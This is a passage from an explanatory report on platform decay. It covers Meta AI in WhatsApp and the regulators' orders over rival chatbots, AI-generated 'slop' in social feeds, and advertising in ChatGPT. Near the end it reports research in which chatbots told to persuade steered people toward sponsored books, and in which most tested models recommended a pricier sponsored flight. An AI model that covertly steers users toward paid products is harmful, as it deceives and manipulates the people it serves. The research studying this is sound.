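3. It sends them through a relay run by another company, so that Meta can't tell whose request it is.
4. The server returns the summary and keeps no copy of the messages.

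This protection is weaker than ordinary end-to-end encryption, because the server has to decrypt the messages to summarise them. A flaw in the hardware or software could expose them, and researchers have found ways to attack similar hardware. But the feature was off by default when Meta introduced it, and it does not amount to Meta reading everyone's chats.

### Conversations and advertising

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change took effect on 16 December and covered text and voice. Meta's example was a person who talks to the assistant about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots.

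The announcement left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. Meta also said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including religion, politics, health and sexual orientation, to choose advertisements. This exclusion does not cover conversations about other subjects that reveal sensitive information indirectly. For example, someone who asks which pushchair fits in a small car has probably revealed that they are expecting a child, without mentioning their health.

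No setting let people keep using the assistant but refuse this use of their conversations. But WhatsApp users were better off than Facebook users, because Meta said it would use their AI conversations to personalise its other apps only if they had linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts. An American who has never linked them can ask Meta AI about boots in WhatsApp without seeing boots on Instagram as a result.

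This policy gives Meta no data from people who never talk to Meta AI, but those who do are giving it something more revealing than a "like", since they may explain what they want and why. Doctorow suggests that Google's AI buttons were meant to impress investors. Meta's policy gives it a more direct reason to promote its assistant, because every conversation may now help it sell advertising. However, Meta had put the button in WhatsApp more than a year before it announced the policy.

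### The ban on other chatbots

Companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* that Meta designed this service for customer support, but that companies also used it to offer chatbots such as ChatGPT. Users could message these chatbots in the same app they used to message friends.

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar AI companies from using the service if AI was the "primary" function they offered. Meta would decide what counted as primary "in its sole discretion". A bank could still use AI to answer its customers' questions. According to the Italian Competition Authority, the ban applied to new chatbots from 15 October and to those already on WhatsApp from 15 January 2026. After that, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

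*Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026) sets out Meta's defence in detail. Carlos Jacques Vieira Gomes handled the case at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, after two makers of AI assistants, Luzia and Zapia, complained. Meta's first argument is that a chatbot could exchange millions of messages without paying anything. Meta charges businesses for marketing messages, order updates and login codes, but lets them reply free for 24 hours after a customer's most recent message. Meta says it can afford the free replies because it expects the same businesses to send paid messages too, whereas a chatbot only replies.

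Meta also argued that the chatbots were overloading its systems and blamed them for three interruptions to the service. Its third argument was that rivals did not need WhatsApp because they had their own apps.

Gomes was not persuaded that chatbots had caused the overloading. Meta had offered no technical evidence linking the interruptions to chatbots, and it had let existing ones carry on for three months, which it was unlikely to have done in an emergency. There were also no reports of damage in Italy, where regulators had already made Meta let chatbots stay. He also pointed out that Meta had publicly encouraged AI companies to build on its apps. The argument about money is stronger, but it is a better reason to charge chatbot companies than to ban them.

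### A fee instead of a ban

Meta then switched to charging a fee. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update* puts the Brazilian fee at $0.0625 for each message a chatbot sent, starting on 11 March 2026. In Italy it was about five euro cents, according to press reports that Gomes cites.

At the Brazilian rate, sending one user ten replies a day would cost a chatbot's maker $18.75 over 30 days. That is close to the monthly price of a standard ChatGPT subscription, so a company offering a free assistant would struggle to cover it. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy at the European Commission, says in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee kept WhatsApp closed in practice to every assistant except Meta's own.

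Meta replied that regulators were letting OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta has a point, because carrying a chatbot with millions of users costs it money. A fee close to that cost would be easier to defend than five cents a message or nothing. Chan notes that Ribera gave no details of why the fee was unsustainable.

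### Italy, Brazil and the European Union

Italy acted first. In December 2025 its competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025) argues that the terms could limit market access and technical progress in chatbots, and cause harm that a later ruling could not undo. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). The authority closed its case in June 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* explains that the authority had lost jurisdiction in April, when the European Commission extended its own investigation to Italy.

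Brazil issued a similar order on 12 January 2026. WhatsApp has about 150 million users there, and the complainants say that 99% of Brazilians with smartphones have it installed. Gomes argued that Meta could have a reason to remove chatbots even if they made WhatsApp more useful. In his view, a growing platform benefits from other companies' products, but a dominant one may gain more by shutting them out, especially if it sells something similar.

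A Brazilian court suspended the order in January and reinstated it on 3 March, and CADE's tribunal then upheld it unanimously. Meta introduced its fee a few days later, and CADE decided that the fee broke the order because chatbots had previously paid nothing extra. Meta argued that the order did not prohibit charging and that its price was commercially reasonable. In April the tribunal upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day (about 91 million reais a year) until the company complied. The main investigation appears to still be open.

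The European Commission began its investigation in December 2025 and issued its order on 9 June 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta had five working days to restore the free access that chatbots had before 15 October. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Ribera said the market could otherwise have tipped irreversibly towards one company before the Commission reached a decision. The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

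Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected the same arguments Meta had made in Brazil, about overloaded systems and rivals not needing WhatsApp. The appeal and the main investigation both appear undecided.

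To issue an interim order, the Commission only has to show that a breach of the law looks likely at first sight, so it could still lose the final case. In 2001 it issued an interim order against the data company IMS Health, which a court suspended within months. In *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the law firm Steptoe expects the final case to depend on whether rivals cannot do without WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. ChatGPT became popular through its own website and app, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that WhatsApp is indispensable. Luzia and Zapia have a better case, because they say most of their users reach them through WhatsApp.

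None of these orders requires Meta to remove the blue button. The Italian investigation began with the complaint that Meta had imposed its assistant on people, but the Commission's order deals only with access for competitors' assistants, which does little to help people who want no assistant in WhatsApp.

### Three complaints and three stages

Complaints about Meta AI in WhatsApp concern different people and fit the theory of enshittification in different ways, though critics often treat them as a single abuse.

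| Complaint | Who loses | Who gains | How to refuse | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | People who don't want an assistant | Meta | Ignore the button | None |
| Conversations used for advertising | People who talk to Meta AI | Advertisers and Meta | Don't use it, or keep WhatsApp unlinked | Second |
| Ban on rival chatbots | Their makers, and people who prefer them | Meta | Use the rival's own app | Third |

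WhatsApp's early years fit the first stage well, because its founders refused to carry advertising and charged users at most about a dollar a year. Meta's advertising policy resembles the second stage because Meta takes something from users and gives advertisers part of the benefit. But the policy affects only people who choose to talk to the assistant, and they get its help in return. Facebook's users had no choice about what happened to their feed.

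The ban looks like the third stage, in which a platform turns on the businesses that depend on it. Luzia and Zapia say they built their businesses around WhatsApp at Meta's invitation. However, they were not paying customers. The airlines and shops that do pay kept their access, and may even have benefited from the ban if the chatbots really were straining the system. Competition lawyers have a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on stages, which is that Meta was using a dominant product to win a second market.

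The clutter doesn't match a stage of enshittification because no business customer benefits from it, but it does depend on lock-in. If people could take their contacts with them to another app, Meta would have more reason to offer an off switch, as Mozilla did in Firefox. Lock-in is also why companies with rival chatbots want to offer them on WhatsApp, whose users cannot easily leave.

### How many people use Meta AI

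Meta said in 2024 that nearly 500 million people used Meta AI each month, and in May 2025 that a billion did. These figures cover all of Meta's apps and, like Google's figures for Gemini, include people who tried the assistant only once.

But much of the use is clearly deliberate. In July 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that people asked Meta AI more questions in WhatsApp than in any of the company's other apps. They were messaging it directly to look things up, get help with homework and make images, all of which take more than an accidental button press.

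The use of chatbots that Meta later banned is better evidence that people want an assistant in WhatsApp. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. ChatGPT had no blue button or place in the search bar, so they had to find it themselves. The figure also suggests how much placement matters, because Meta AI reached far more people even though ChatGPT was better known. The comparison is rough, since Meta's figure of a billion users includes Facebook and Instagram.

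Price may matter too. Gomes points out that Brazilian phone companies often don't count WhatsApp towards a customer's data allowance. Someone on a cheap plan can then talk to Meta AI without using any of that allowance, while a rival's separate app would use some. This weakens Meta's argument that competitors can rely on their own apps. Some people may also use Meta AI because it is the cheapest assistant to reach, even if they would prefer another.

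## AI-generated posts in social media feeds

WhatsApp gave people an AI assistant but did not change the messages they get from friends. On TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, AI also produces many of the posts people see. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content produced in bulk. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) describe a typical example, a one-minute video with 186.5 million views in which a poor ginger cat with human fingers saves up for a ring, then loses his partner to a rich white cat.

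### How slop reaches a feed

Slop is profitable because it costs so little to make. eWeek's *AI Conquers YouTube* puts the cost of a video at a few cents. Suppose a video costs 10 cents, one in 1,000 becomes popular and earns $300, and the rest earn nothing. Making 1,000 videos would cost $100 and bring in $300. If each video cost $20 instead, making 1,000 would lose $19,700.

The platform's ranking software finds the rare success by showing a new video to a few people, recording how long they watch and whether they like, share or comment, and showing it to many more if the figures are good. Someone who keeps watching an AI-generated video to work out what is wrong with a cat's hands may produce much the same figures as someone who is enjoying it. Because feeds now recommend so many posts from strangers, the maker doesn't need followers. Li and Banks cite an interview in which Jagjit Chawla,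 a Facebook vice president, said the company treats slop the same way as posts made by people.

Platforms also pay creators for popular posts. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program is open to people whose videos had at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed a maker of AI cat videos who had an unusually good month after adding already popular "Italian brainrot" characters, such as a shark in Nike shoes.

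The companies also supply some of the tools. YouTube built Google's video generator, Veo 3, into Shorts, its feed of short videos. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI videos, and OpenAI released a similar app called Sora, which is now defunct. Slop that appears among other posts is harder to avoid than a separate feed, which people who don't want AI videos can leave unopened.

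### Who gets the money

In 2024 404 Media traced some of Facebook's strangest AI pictures to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines. One picture showed an emaciated old man covered in insects. Meta, which earns nearly all of its income from advertising, invited some page owners into a bonus programme that paid them according to how people responded to their posts, so a picture that drew thousands of shocked or pitying comments could earn money. Instructors on YouTube explained how to make such pictures, and others sold guides on Telegram. Some of the evidence of large payments came from people who sold advice on how to get them and so had a reason to pick the best examples.

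Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, checked 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that posted nothing but AI-generated slop, according to RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users*. Together, these channels had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each. The AI Track's *Study Reveals Over 20% of YouTube Recommendations Are AI-Generated “Slop”* explains that Kapwing used the midpoint of the earnings range that the statistics site Social Blade gives for each channel. These ranges are very wide because Social Blade doesn't know what advertisers paid, and short videos usually earn much less per view than long ones, so the true total could be far below $117 million.

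Some of the money that AI slop earns would otherwise have gone to human creators. YouTube divides part of the advertising income from Shorts among creators according to their share of views. If slop takes 20% of the views and the total income stays the same, the other creators together earn a fifth less.

Elezea's *Social Media Is Now Parasocial Media* (2026) quotes the researcher danah boyd, who says many major platforms are now in the third stage of enshittification because they have become places to broadcast rather than to socialise. Slop partly fits this stage, because users and human creators both lose something. But the platforms share money with the people who make slop, so not all of the value goes to shareholders.

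### How much of a feed is AI-generated

Only the platforms can randomly sample what all their users see. Kapwing instead opened a new account on YouTube in 2025 and another on TikTok in 2026, and staff checked the first 500 videos on each for AI by eye. Drecksler (2026) gives the counts in *TikTok serves three times as much AI slop as YouTube*, along with results from more than 10,000 TikTok videos in 20 categories. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube’s AI Slop Problem and How Marketers Can Compete* mentions a peer-reviewed study of medical videos that found much less AI.

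| Videos examined | AI-generated |
|---|---|
| First 500 on a new TikTok account | 59% |
| First 500 on a new YouTube Shorts account | 21% |
| Children's videos on TikTok | 57% |
| Science, health and history videos on TikTok | About a third in each category |
| Fashion, music and fitness videos on TikTok | Under 2% in each category |
| Over 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok | 5.3% |

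Each of the first two figures comes from a single account, and a second account might have received a different mix. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports that the first 16 Shorts contained no slop and that the share then rose steadily. Someone who has used YouTube for years may see far less slop, because YouTube can base its recommendations on their viewing history. Kapwing also tested the platforms at different times, publishing its YouTube count by December 2025 and testing TikTok in May 2026. It cannot tell whether YouTube's algorithm favours slop or people just upload a lot of it.

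The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* calls the method "transparent but subjective". People also miss many AI videos. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026), reviewers recognised 68.6% of videos from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones. If Kapwing's staff also recognised only 52.9% of AI videos and never mistook a real video for AI, the true share on YouTube would be about 40% (21% ÷ 0.529).

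The same correction for TikTok gives 111%, which is impossible. Kapwing's staff must therefore have caught a larger share of AI-generated videos there than the correction assumes, or wrongly counted some real videos. The reviewers in the other study had to judge realistic videos of disasters, which are harder to recognise as AI-generated than a cartoon cat with human hands. The 21% and 59% are probably too low, if anything, but we can't say by how much.

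Meta has a better way to measure this. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, describe software that the company uses to find AI-generated posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In tests, 88.6% of the posts it flagged were AI-generated (its precision), and it caught 85.3% of all AI-generated posts (its recall). An estimate of the true share is

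share flagged × precision ÷ recall

If the software flagged 20% of posts, the true share would be about 21%, because the posts it missed would roughly cancel its false alarms. Precision would be lower on a platform where AI posts were rarer, so the same correction would not work everywhere. The researchers identified AI posts largely by looking for words such as "Midjourney" in the text or comments, which weakens the tests because a convincing picture that nobody had questioned could count as real. Yang and colleagues do not say what share of posts the software flags on any of the three platforms.

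### Labels, filters and payments

Many AI tools attach a hidden note to each file recording how they made it, which platforms can use to label the file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the test content from OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

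Better labels would do little about AI slop, because the main labeling rules are meant to prevent deception. TikTok, YouTube and Meta generally require a label only when a post looks realistic enough to fool someone. Someone who posts an AI-generated ginger cat that nobody would mistake for real can therefore leave the label off.

A filter would help more. Pinterest has introduced one, and TikTok lets people reduce the amount of AI content they see. Drecksler reports that TikTok's default feed still contained a lot of AI content afterwards, so the control helps only those who look for it. Its effectiveness also depends on how well TikTok can recognise AI videos.

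YouTube has done more to restrict payments. In 2025 it extended a rule against earning money from repetitive videos to cover mass-produced ones, and its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made "managing AI slop" a priority for 2026. Indicator found 55 false or misleading videos about police officers getting their comeuppance, with hundreds of millions of views. YouTube then removed 13 channels, which it had evidently not caught itself despite their huge audiences. In February 2026, in response to later reporting by Indicator, it banned six channels and stopped paying four others.

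Meta tested showing some people less AI slop. Its software checked posts with more than 500 views and identified creators who posted an excessive amount of AI content. Meta then demoted those creators' posts for new and occasional users, but exempted creators with high engagement. After six weeks, views among occasional users had risen by 0.21% compared with a control group, and young adults were using the service slightly more often.

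The test suggests that Meta loses a little from unpopular slop, which gives it a reason to remove it. This is evidence against the common view, which Karpf (2025) expresses in *The end of optimization*, that Facebook "welcomes the slop" and loses nothing by making its service worse. But Meta left the most popular AI creators alone, so we don't know whether people would be happier without them. Their posts are the most likely to make money for Meta even if people regret watching them.

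### How Reddit users describe slop

Li and Banks wanted to know what ordinary users mean by "AI slop". They collected 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase, written between January 2023 and October 2025 in six forums, and sorted them by theme. A post could belong to more than one theme, so the counts in the table add up to more than 516.

| Theme | Posts and comments | Typical remarks |
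|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Merged bodies, cruelty to animals, plots that make no sense |
| Algorithms that push slop | 110 | Crowded feeds, "not interested" buttons that don't work |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming creators and executives, blocking channels, leaving |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoying the videos, missing the older internet |

Some posters blamed the platforms' profit motive, saying that companies would make a service worse if it made them money. This fits Doctorow's theory, but it was a minority view even among these posters. Li and Banks put 41 posts and comments (about 8%) in the category of platform decay, and not all of those mentioned profit. More people (68) said they enjoyed some of the content.

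The study can't show whether feeds have got worse. A search for "AI slop" mostly finds people who already use an insulting name for the content, and some of the forums exist to collect bad examples. Posters who missed the "old YouTube" were relying on memory. Others rejected pictures only because AI had made them, even one whose message they liked. Li and Banks note that visible faults may disappear as the tools improve. To measure a decline in quality, researchers would need to show people feeds from different years without telling them which year each came from.

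### Thelot's denial

Ruby Thelot, who teaches design and media theory at New York University, thinks the platforms haven't declined. In an article that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published around 1 September 2026, he argues that platforms have adapted to a younger and more global audience, and that early users mistake their own disappointment for a general decline. 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real* quotes him: "Perhaps the reason why the platform seems worse is because your life has changed." He calls the critics' attitude "platform narcissism" and says the theory of enshittification gives them an excuse to stay on services they claim to hate.

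His main example is Instagram. In a passage that net.wars' *Network lock-in* quotes, he says that more people use it every year, and that they spend longer on it each day and report being more satisfied. He could be right about many people. A feed full of strangers' videos may be better for a 20-year-old who wants entertainment, though worse for a 50-year-old who wants news of friends. But Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, replies that a changing audience is only one reason platforms change. He thinks the trouble starts when they change to make more money from advertising and surveillance.

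a16z has a financial interest in this argument. 404 Media notes that it invested in the companies Thelot defends. It was an early investor in Instagram, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen joined Facebook's board in 2008. It was also an early backer of the newsletter platform Substack, according to *Marc Andreessen on the front foot*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The internet isn’t just like real life, a top VC says*, made a similar point about an essay in praise of online life by one of the firm's partners. Thelot's evidence may still be sound, and anyone can check the survey he relies on.

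The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI, 2026) gave social media 75 out of 100, up one point from the year before and the highest score since it began rating the industry in 2010. The survey's 30,886 responses cover five industries, including video streaming and online betting, so only some of them are about social media. Instagram stayed at 76, Facebook rose from 70 to 72, and TikTok slipped from 77 to 76. Social media still scored higher than only six of the 47 industries in ACSI's ranking.

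404 Media replies that the survey asks about things like loading speed and ease of navigation. It accepts that Instagram loads quickly, but argues that a better survey would ask whether it makes people feel good. This criticism is only partly fair. 404 Media lists 11 of the 15 detailed ratings in ACSI's *Social Media*, and leaves out privacy, trust in advertisements and the balance between advertisements and other posts, all of which improved. ACSI also estimates the overall score with a statistical model based on what people expected, how good they found the service and whether they found it worthwhile, rather than by averaging the detailed ratings, which would give 78.

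ACSI surveys current customers, so its score can rise when unhappy users leave, a problem 404 Media doesn't raise. Suppose 80 users rate a service at 80 and 20 rate it at 50, for an average of 74. If half of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to about 77 although the service hasn't improved. But unhappy users who felt unable to leave would remain in the survey and lower the score, so the record score is some evidence against the idea that most users are trapped and miserable.

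404 Media also cites polls with gloomier results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2026, 35% of respondents said social media stressed them out, and 52% said they spent too much time on it. In a Pew poll, six in ten Americans supported banning children under 16 from social media. People can be satisfied with their own feed and still worry about children, so the Pew result doesn't contradict ACSI's. The Reuters/Ipsos result about time is more relevant, because it suggests that users don't want some of the growth in use that Thelot cites.

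That growth is also disputed. Reason's *The millennial internet is dead, and politicians killed it* (2026) says social media use is declining, and 404 Media mentions that Meta recently reported a drop of 20 million users, its first. Instagram could still be growing while other services shrink.

### Enjoyment, habit and lock-in

Wendy Grossman, who writes net.wars, compares Thelot's evidence to a survey of Clapham Junction, a busy railway station in London. Passengers might use the station more every year because their trains stop there, whatever they think of it. She also cites research from the University of New South Wales, which found that platforms don't need to addict people if they can make them lose enough contacts and business by leaving.

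Experiments that pay people to leave can separate these explanations. Someone who enjoys a service should want it back after a break, even if their friends gave it up too, while someone who uses it from habit may miss it less than they expected. Before the 2018 US elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants were slightly happier without it and used it less once they were free to return. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own future screen time, and many did. The researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

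Lock-in appears as a difference between how people value leaving a platform alone and leaving it together. Bursztyn and colleagues found this difference among American students, who wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram by themselves but, on average, would have paid for everyone to leave. Researchers can't detect it from increased use, which Thelot treats as "revealed" satisfaction. To test his separate claim about decline, they would have to repeat these experiments over several years and see whether the amounts changed.

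A platform could hide AI posts, including the popular ones that Meta spared, from a random group of users for several months. It could measure how people felt as well as how long they scrolled, then offer the filter to everyone. If users felt better without AI posts but scrolled less, the platform would have a financial reason to keep showing them.

AI posts may also weaken lock-in. Reason's *The end of social media* (2026) argues that algorithms and short videos made social media more engaging but also easier to quit. Someone who mainly watches AI-generated cat videos can switch to another app without losing touch with anyone. But the difference between leaving alone and leaving together was larger for TikTok than for Instagram, even though TikTok relies more on videos by strangers. Students may feel they have to watch what their friends are watching, whether a person or AI made it.

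## Advertising in ChatGPT and the forecast for AI assistants

Many critics expect AI assistants to get worse, as earlier platforms did. ChatGPT is a good test because more than a billion people use it each week and OpenAI began showing advertisements in it in February 2026.

In a July 2025 essay, O'Reilly asked Google's Gemini how far AI companies had gone through Doctorow's three stages. Gemini answered that they had nearly finished winning over users and were now courting businesses, with early signs of the third stage. O'Reilly was "a bit more hopeful". He thought companies built around AI were still trying to delight their users, but he worried that investors rather than users were paying for the boom. Gemini's answer is weak evidence either way, because O'Reilly had supplied the theory and Gemini also found signs of decline when he asked about Ford, although it noted that a carmaker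 has no two-sided market like Facebook's.

AI News' *Can AI Avoid the Enshittification Trap* (2025), a repost of Steven Levy's October Wired essay, is about trust. Levy had followed an AI's recommendation after only a glance at the website, since the point of asking an AI is to avoid doing research. He wondered whether such advice would stay reliable once AI companies had to repay their investors. In passages quoted by the blogger Scott, Levy describes the "nightmare" of an AI recommending whichever companies have paid, though he says this wasn't happening yet. Doctorow told him that AI models are so opaque that companies could disguise a decline, and that the industry's "terrible economics" left them unable to wait.

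The Norwegian Consumer Council is the most certain that AI companies will have to recover their losses from users. It expects targeted advertising, sponsored results, paywalls or steep price rises, and says only the method and timing are in question. Openly labelled advertisements would fit this forecast, but they are not the secret paid recommendations that Levy feared.

### How ChatGPT's advertising works

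PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused work on advertising in an internal "code red" directive on 2 December 2025. OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults using the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the plans for businesses and schools have no advertisements. OpenAI says it doesn't show advertisements to people it knows or predicts to be under 18, or near conversations about subjects such as health and politics. By May, American advertisers could also reach people who weren't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. Excluding people under 18 is harder among these users because OpenAI knows less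 about them.

Advertisements appear separately from the answer and are labelled as sponsored. Someone looking for recipes might see one for a meal kit. OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their responses to earlier ones, though people can turn this personalisation off. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement, but cannot read the chats. OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers.

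Free users can turn off the advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. Go subscribers already pay, but they have to move to a more expensive plan to avoid the advertisements.

The system has become more elaborate since the launch. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) told advertisers about "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually means lists of particular people, such as a shop's existing customers. OpenAI also said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. Native advertisements usually resemble the content around them, so this could weaken the separation between advertisements and answers. OpenAI says its measures of trust have stayed strong and that few people dismiss the advertisements, but it hasn't published the figures, and people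 may ignore advertisements without dismissing them.

### From 600 advertisers to 100,000

The business grew quickly. The table gives annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year.

| 2026 | Advertisers | Countries | Annualised advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Over 600 | 1 | Over $100 million |
| Late August | About 20,000 | Over 40 | $1 billion |
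| 21 October | Over 100,000 | 89 | Not given |
| Early December | Not given | Not given | $3 billion |

The March figures come from a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. The August advertiser count comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The October total, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, counts everyone who has run a campaign since the launch, including any who have stopped. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief gave the latest figure just after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. The figure was $2 billion before the holidays.

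In Doctorow's second stage, a platform gives businesses a bargain at its users' expense, but ChatGPT's first advertisers hardly got one. PPC Land says they paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000. OpenAI opened the system to smaller American businesses in May. In August, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing. OpenAI answered such doubts by citing an online shop that made three times what it spent on advertising, but one shop's results don't show how advertisers did in general.

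### Advertising in other assistants

Other companies have handled advertising differently. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) noted that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to choose advertisements. Snapchat uses location data and conversations with My AI for the same purpose, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target advertisements in its other apps, and Google puts some advertisements inside AI Overviews.

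Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, when its Super Bowl advertisements mocked chatbots that carry advertising and promised that its assistant, Claude, would not. AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy* reports that Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and accused it of selling an expensive product to "rich people". He also said that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole country. Anthropic offers a free version, but it earns most of its money from businesses, so it gives up less by refusing advertisements than OpenAI would.

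A company with an older advertising business also has that revenue to protect. *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?* describes a hypothetical chatbot that finds a product in two clicks instead of 14. Shoppers would see fewer advertisements, which would threaten the more than $60 billion that Amazon earns from advertising. Amazon could respond by making a better product, keeping such chatbots out, or filling its own chatbot with advertising. OpenAI had no advertising business when it launched ChatGPT, but it is now building one.

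### What happens when the chatbot does the selling

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a scenario closer to the one Levy feared. They asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a Kindle book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

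| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

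The accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as zero. Most people noticed none, but among those who noticed the persuasive chatbot's bias, 80% of the guesses were right.

Placing sponsored books first made little difference to sales, but a chatbot that tried to persuade people to buy them sold more than twice as many as one that only placed them first. ChatGPT's advertisements are separate from its answers, so the 61% does not describe what OpenAI does today. It does indicate what OpenAI could earn by breaking its promise.

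The book was free, and fewer than four in ten people valued their choice enough to turn down $1 for it, so they had little reason to resist a suggestion. Someone buying a laptop might check more carefully. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book. When they learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points.

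The labels did not clearly help, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues had a similar result with 179 people, some of whom used a chatbot that worked products into its answers. Even when the chatbot carried a notice about advertising, about half of its users didn't detect any advertising. People found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers with none, but they trusted the chatbot less when it carried the notice. Each group had only about 60 people, so the ratings are imprecise. If they are right, a company loses some of its users' trust by labelling its advertisements but not by hiding them.

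A blunter warning may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed a public policy with a chatbot. Telling some of them beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive, and 79% of those warned remembered the warning. Salvi and colleagues also warned people, but their warning worked less well. The subject may explain the difference, because people often have opinions to defend about policy, but not about a book they have never heard of.

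Users can sometimes protect themselves with a short request to the assistant, but they will only make one if they suspect a problem. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 AI models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator. In the paper's own run of the test on 12 models, a short request from the user largely removed the effect. The best request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI.

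Researchers could also check OpenAI's promise from outside by asking the same shopping questions from many free accounts, half with advertising on and half with it off. If advertisers' products came up more often in answers to the accounts with advertising on, advertising would probably be influencing the answers.

People may still prefer advertising to the alternatives. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) found in four experiments with 1,063 people that free users would rather have a full version with advertisements than a limited one without. Some subscribers also said they would downgrade to the version with advertisements, though fewer did when offered two plans with advertisements. The risk that subscribers will downgrade gives a company a reason to keep its free version limited even after advertising starts to pay for it.

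### Whether assistants can stay this cheap

The Norwegian Consumer Council is right that OpenAI loses a great deal of money. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which means the company spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives the loss as $13.5 billion, possibly because "adjusted" figures leave out some costs.

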